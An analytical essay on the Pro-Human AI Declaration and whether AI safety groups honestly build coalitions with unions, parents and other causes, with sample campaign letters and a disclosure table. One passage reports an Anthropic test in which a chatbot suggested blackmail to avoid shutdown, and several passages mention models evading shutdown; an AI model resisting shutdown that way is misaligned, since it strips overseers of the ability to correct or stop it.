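The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings. Companies would have to test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, label AI-generated content and build off-switches into powerful systems. Governments would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. A reader can accept any one principle and reject the others. None of them depends on the claim that a present harm leads to a catastrophe, so the declaration only lists concerns.

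The preamble does connect them. The Future of Life Institute calls its sequence, from AI companions to AI in most jobs, a "race to replace", which also gives the two a shared cause in competition between companies. That cause is easier to defend, because the same few companies sell companion chatbots and tools for automating work. The sequence is weaker because a teenager confiding in a chatbot does not help an employer replace an accountant.

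The word "replace" makes three different losses in the sequence look like stages of a single process. A translator loses a wage when an employer replaces them with a program, and a lonely person loses a relationship when they replace a friend with a chatbot. The preamble also mentions a fringe that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", which would mean the loss of a species.

The PDF version attributes the preamble to the institute alone, and the signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles. So it would be wrong to say the teachers' union believes that chatbot companions lead to the replacement of humanity.

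### A bridge for the union, closer to an extension for the organiser

For most signatories, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is an example of frame bridging, since they could sign it without changing their aims. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, made this explicit in a supplemental statement on the declaration's website. The institute supports the spirit of the principles but adds that work is "an essential element of human dignity" and must be central to AI policy. Its own list of eight policies includes stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in AI research, but nothing about superintelligence.

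The union institute also stresses AI's limitations and denies that its adoption is inevitable, while the preamble warns that AI could take most jobs. The two organisations may disagree about how capable AI will become but can still agree that people should stay in charge of it.

For the Future of Life Institute, the declaration is closer to frame extension. The institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", and it now supports principles on children's attachment to chatbots and on AI monopolies. If it uses its money and political influence to advance these principles, it has extended its aims. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, reports that the institute is spending up to $8 million on advertisements in five states, aimed at people who already feel AI's effects. The advertisements show that the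 institute wants these people's support. A better test of whether it has extended its aims would be whether it kept working for a child-safety law after winning a ban on superintelligence.

Signing together did not end the old quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, also signed. A month after the launch, the center's president, Merve Hickok, complained that funding for the opposing AI camps had polarised the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026).

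### Who knew the organiser's main reason?

The organisations that signed had a fair chance to learn what the Future of Life Institute wanted. The ban on superintelligence is the third principle in the document, and well-known extinction-risk groups were at the meeting. Signatories could also publish reservations, as the Project Liberty Institute did when it wrote that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

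The public had less information. In Hardin's press release, the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, mentions harm to children, lost jobs and billionaires' power, but not extinction. The declaration does not contain the word "extinction" either.

The campaign group Ekō collects public signatures on at least two web pages. On its page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Ekō says AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out". It also mentions surveillance, addicted children, and higher energy and healthcare bills, but doesn't explain how any of these could lead to humanity's destruction. The other page, *Pro Human Declaration*, opens with technology billionaires "infiltrating the highest levels of government" and omits the warning about wiping us out.

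Neither page mentions the ban on superintelligence, though both link to the full declaration. Someone who signs without following the link may not know they have endorsed a ban. One page also includes a complaint about energy bills, but none of the 33 principles would lower them. Ekō could fix the first problem by adding one sentence: "By signing, you also support a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe." It could fix the second by dropping the complaint or campaigning for a measure that would lower energy bills.

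Many signatories would probably not mind the ban. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with it and 9% disagreed. The poll's headline figure is that 80% preferred a statement combining human control, limits on concentrated power, child protection, privacy and company accountability, but this doesn't show which of these they cared about. The poll also didn't test whether people would trust the coalition less if they knew that its organiser's main concern was catastrophe.

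### The case for a broad movement

Two of the declaration's signatories want AI safety groups to do much more to work with other causes. Alex McCoy, who leads the left-wing side of the political advocacy group Humans First, argues in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape them. He thinks rich technologists' talk of extinction will never bring crowds out to protest, but that concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will.

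McCoy calls those issues "symptoms" and attributes them to unaccountable investors and executives who are concentrating power in their companies. This shared cause explains the risk of concentrated power better than the risk of AI takeover, since a government laboratory could also lose control of a system. If AI safety groups adopted McCoy's explanation, they might gain allies but end up campaigning against a different problem.

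John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer, "My primary concern is x-risk", meaning existential risk. But he believes that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", and he wants campaigners to reach out to people who worry about their children or a nearby data centre. Sherman was candid with the readers of a publication about AI, and the parents he hopes to recruit need to hear the same thing, because otherwise they may think his main concern is the same as theirs.

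The article describes loss of control and gradual disempowerment as "natural extensions" of concentrated power and job displacement. The evidence on job loss supports at most the claim about gradual disempowerment.

PauseAI US has a clearer rule for a broad movement. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that it welcomes people with any concern about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. In the same article, Cathy Rogers, a consultant to Social Change Lab, makes a similar point about the climate movement, whose many groups disagree about tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She is unsure whether striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and AI safety researchers could find a shared goal.

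### The case against one

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht predicts that a popular movement would drift away from catastrophic risk. Popular movements need stable demands, but useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement built on pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, for example, would now be making an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can shift their demands from seat belts to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects members to turn to causes with more obvious appeal, such as inequality, discrimination or general hostility to technology companies.

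Leicht also fears that a movement built by AI safety funders would discredit public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He thinks opposition to the ban succeeded partly because senators believed it was genuine. If professional campaigners had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed angry calls as manufactured.

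Humans First has already faced this accusation. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and gave it an initial loan, according to NBC reporting cited in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* asked whether Amy Kremer, a longtime Trump supporter who led the group's right-wing side, was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched. The loan doesn't show that Kremer's concerns are insincere. But a group in this position should disclose its funding on the day it launches, so supporters don't first learn about it from a critic.

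Leicht would rather have several narrow groups that each speak for people such as artists, workers or the young. His model is Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material. One advantage he sees is that a controversy would do less damage to AI safety organisations if the narrow groups "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused". That is reasonable when a group really represents its members. But if an AI safety funder created a youth group mainly to prevent extinction, hiding that aim would produce the manufactured support that Leicht warns about.

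*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a narrower argument than its title suggests. It describes an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, but who posts constantly about zoning reform between interviews. People would doubt that she believed in the asteroid. The essay's examples of harmful distractions are opinions on matters unrelated to AI, such as housing and the Middle East. By its test, campaigners should engage in whatever politics is necessary to prevent extinction or disempowerment, which could include allying with a union.

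The essay blames climate activists for taking up so many other causes that sceptical Republicans saw climate policy as part of a left-wing package. Rogers treats the movement's variety as a strength. Both could be right, because a movement can attract more supporters while becoming more partisan.

Some AI safety supporters raise a different objection. They think adequate policies, such as barring private individuals from owning more than eight of the chips used to train AI or negotiating an international pause with China, are too drastic to win support from people who don't understand the danger. A union that joined a coalition because of layoffs would have little reason to accept either policy. The objection is strong when a coalition recruits people over one concern and then asks them to support an extreme remedy for another. It is much weaker when the coalition seeks a modest law, such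 as compulsory testing, that each member already has its own reason to want.

Broad alliances can also disappoint the people who started them. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction from AI, attended a London protest in February 2026 organised by PauseAI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug. He described most of the speeches as "frankly dumb" and the mood as generic hostility to large technology companies, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Hazelden supports alliances between groups that disagree deeply, but he didn't feel the other group was cooperating with him.

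Allies' reasons can also affect what a law does. Spitfire News reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, has strongly implied that the bill's purpose is to keep children from learning about transgender people. A parent might support the bill to protect children from addictive apps. If officials enforced it as Blackburn seems to want, that parent would have helped pass a law they might oppose.

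### Is it manipulative to choose a message because it works?

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says he thinks some campaigners choose their concerns dishonestly. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that he says are "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". His main example is the British trial that found warnings about extinction much less effective than other arguments. He expects a flood of messages about warfare and the environment as a result.

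Ng has his own interest in this debate. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI, and he supports a White House proposal to prevent states from restricting AI development. His letter is also one-sided in places. He asserts that slowing the construction of data centres would harm the environment, but leaves out their effects on local water supplies and electricity bills. This doesn't make his charge false, but readers should apply his standard to him as well.

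The charge is too broad because testing a message is not evidence of insincerity. A doctor might want a teenager to stop smoking mainly because of lung cancer, but mention bad breath first because she knows teenagers worry about it more. She believes both warnings, and quitting would help with both problems. Her choice of order is ordinary persuasion, and she would gladly discuss cancer if the teenager asked.

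A doctor can honestly warn a smoker about bad breath to get him to quit, provided she believes smoking causes it and isn't using the worry to sell him a cancer scan. An AI safety group can likewise start with job loss if it believes its own claims about jobs and its proposal would help workers. It becomes manipulative if it exaggerates the job losses, or uses workers' fears to win support for a ban that would leave their jobs just as insecure. A campaign also has more reason than the doctor to state its main aim at the start, because it will negotiate on its members' behalf.

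Ng asks whether campaigners hold a stable position or promote whatever will sway the public at the time. That is a sensible check if readers apply it over months. A group that had talked only about extinction might begin to talk about water use after a favourable trial result. If it then hired someone to work on water policy, it probably meant what it said. If it dropped the subject as soon as another message tested better, Ng's suspicion would be justified.

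Some campaigners openly describe this work as part of their strategy. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later group of more than 50 organisations that Aguirre co-founded, plans campaigns built on "messaging proven to move people from concern to action". If the coalition tests only whether messages move people to act, it may favour misleading ones.

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a YouTube video by Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched the video until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. The detail may be accurate, but the title needed the words "in a test", because people who saw only the title could think that an AI system had killed someone.

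Candour about catastrophic risk does not always drive listeners away. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die", and finds that they usually want to hear more. His experience suggests that a speaker with time to explain has less need to raise the risk indirectly. It doesn't contradict the trial, because people who have chosen to talk to him are an easier audience than people who receive a leaflet.

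### When allies use one word for different things

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, calls an alliance "conflationary" when its members unite around a word they understand differently. In *Conflationary Alliances*, he gives the example of people who have different notions of justice but team up to fight for it because they all agree that "justice" is very good. He suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way.

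Members of such an alliance have a reason not to define their shared word too precisely, because they may find that they want different things and stop trusting one another. They can keep working together if they leave it vague, but they can't settle disagreements they haven't noticed.

The declaration's first heading, "Keeping Humans in Charge", could easily have this effect. A teachers' union may take it to mean that schools shouldn't let software grade pupils, and a pastor may take it to mean that machines shouldn't give moral guidance. PauseAI wants people to be able to stop a dangerous system. If a company built a model with a perfectly reliable off-switch and sold it to schools as a replacement for teachers, PauseAI's main fear would ease, but the union would be furious.

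The declaration's detailed principles reduce this problem, since "off-switch" is much harder to misunderstand than "in charge". People who sign the full declaration are therefore less likely to mean different things by it than people who use Ekō's second sign-up page, which asks them to support only the five headings. An incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support a specific measure for different reasons, would avoid the problem.

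Critch tries to build an alliance on a conflated word only when he is willing to say so, for example by telling people that many of them "might mean a different thing by X". He doesn't think every broad alliance relies on confusion, and he doesn't tell people to leave those that do. His practice is a good minimum, but a coalition asking for a law should also define the word, because a court or regulator will eventually have to.

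### One appeal written three ways

Suppose a group that mainly fears extinction writes to parents about a bill that would make companies pay for independent tests of new AI models before release. The tests would cover both harm to children and attempts by the models to evade a shutdown.

A candid version might read: "We started this group because we fear that people could lose control of AI and that everyone could die. We also believe that some chatbots are harming children now. This bill would require tests for both dangers, but only in new models." Parents learn the group's main motive and that the bill leaves out existing models, and the letter doesn't imply that one danger leads to the other. The group could improve the letter by saying whether it would accept a bill without the child-safety tests.

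Suppose a group worried mainly about people losing control of AI writes to parents, "Some chatbots are harming children. Support the bill that would make companies test new models before release." Both sentences are fair, and the bill would help. But parents will probably assume the group works on child safety and trust it to defend the bill's protections for children in negotiations. The group can fix the letter by adding, "Our main reason for supporting the bill is the risk that people lose control of AI."

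A misleading version of the letter would read, "First AI came for our children. Next it will escape our control. Protect your kids by supporting a ban on superintelligence." The words "first" and "next" suggest a sequence that the group has no evidence for. This version also replaces the testing bill with a ban that would do nothing about the chatbots children already use.

To repair it, the group has to separate the two subjects: "Some chatbots are harming children, and we support new rules for them. Today we are asking for something else, a ban on superintelligence, because we fear it could kill everyone, including your children." This still appeals to parents' love for their children, but it now cites the danger that the ban is meant to prevent. The group must also actually support the chatbot rules.

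### What a coalition can publish

A coalition can publish its shared demand, each member's main reason for supporting it, and the points on which members would disagree. The table shows what an invented coalition for the same testing bill might put on its website.

| Member | Main reason | What it needs from the bill | What would make it leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade union | Employers are using AI to replace its members | Public test results that show which jobs a model can do | A deal that keeps the results secret from workers |
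| Parents' group | Chatbots have harmed children | Tests for emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm | A deal that limits the tests to catastrophic risk |
| Extinction-risk group | People could lose control of AI | Tests of whether a model evades a shutdown | A deal that limits the tests to products for children |

Below the table, the coalition could add: "We all want independent tests before release. We do not agree on whether companies should pause AI development, and supporting this bill does not commit you to a pause." It should also name its main funders and explain what they want.

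If all this is published, a lobbyist could learn from the last column which concession might split the coalition, and offer to drop the tests for children in return for a less strict law. The members could therefore keep the exact limits private and publish a less exact version. They have less excuse for concealing their main reasons or funding, since supporters rely on both when deciding whom to trust.

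Paid speakers should disclose the same things. ControlAI sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science programme that drew 1.8 million views. But Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers of any sponsored video should be able to learn who paid for it, what the sponsor wants and whether the presenter agrees.

A coalition also needs to update its disclosures when its demands change. If the testing bill lost its child-safety tests in a late compromise, the organisers would have to tell the parents who had signed and stop counting them as supporters until they agreed to the new version.
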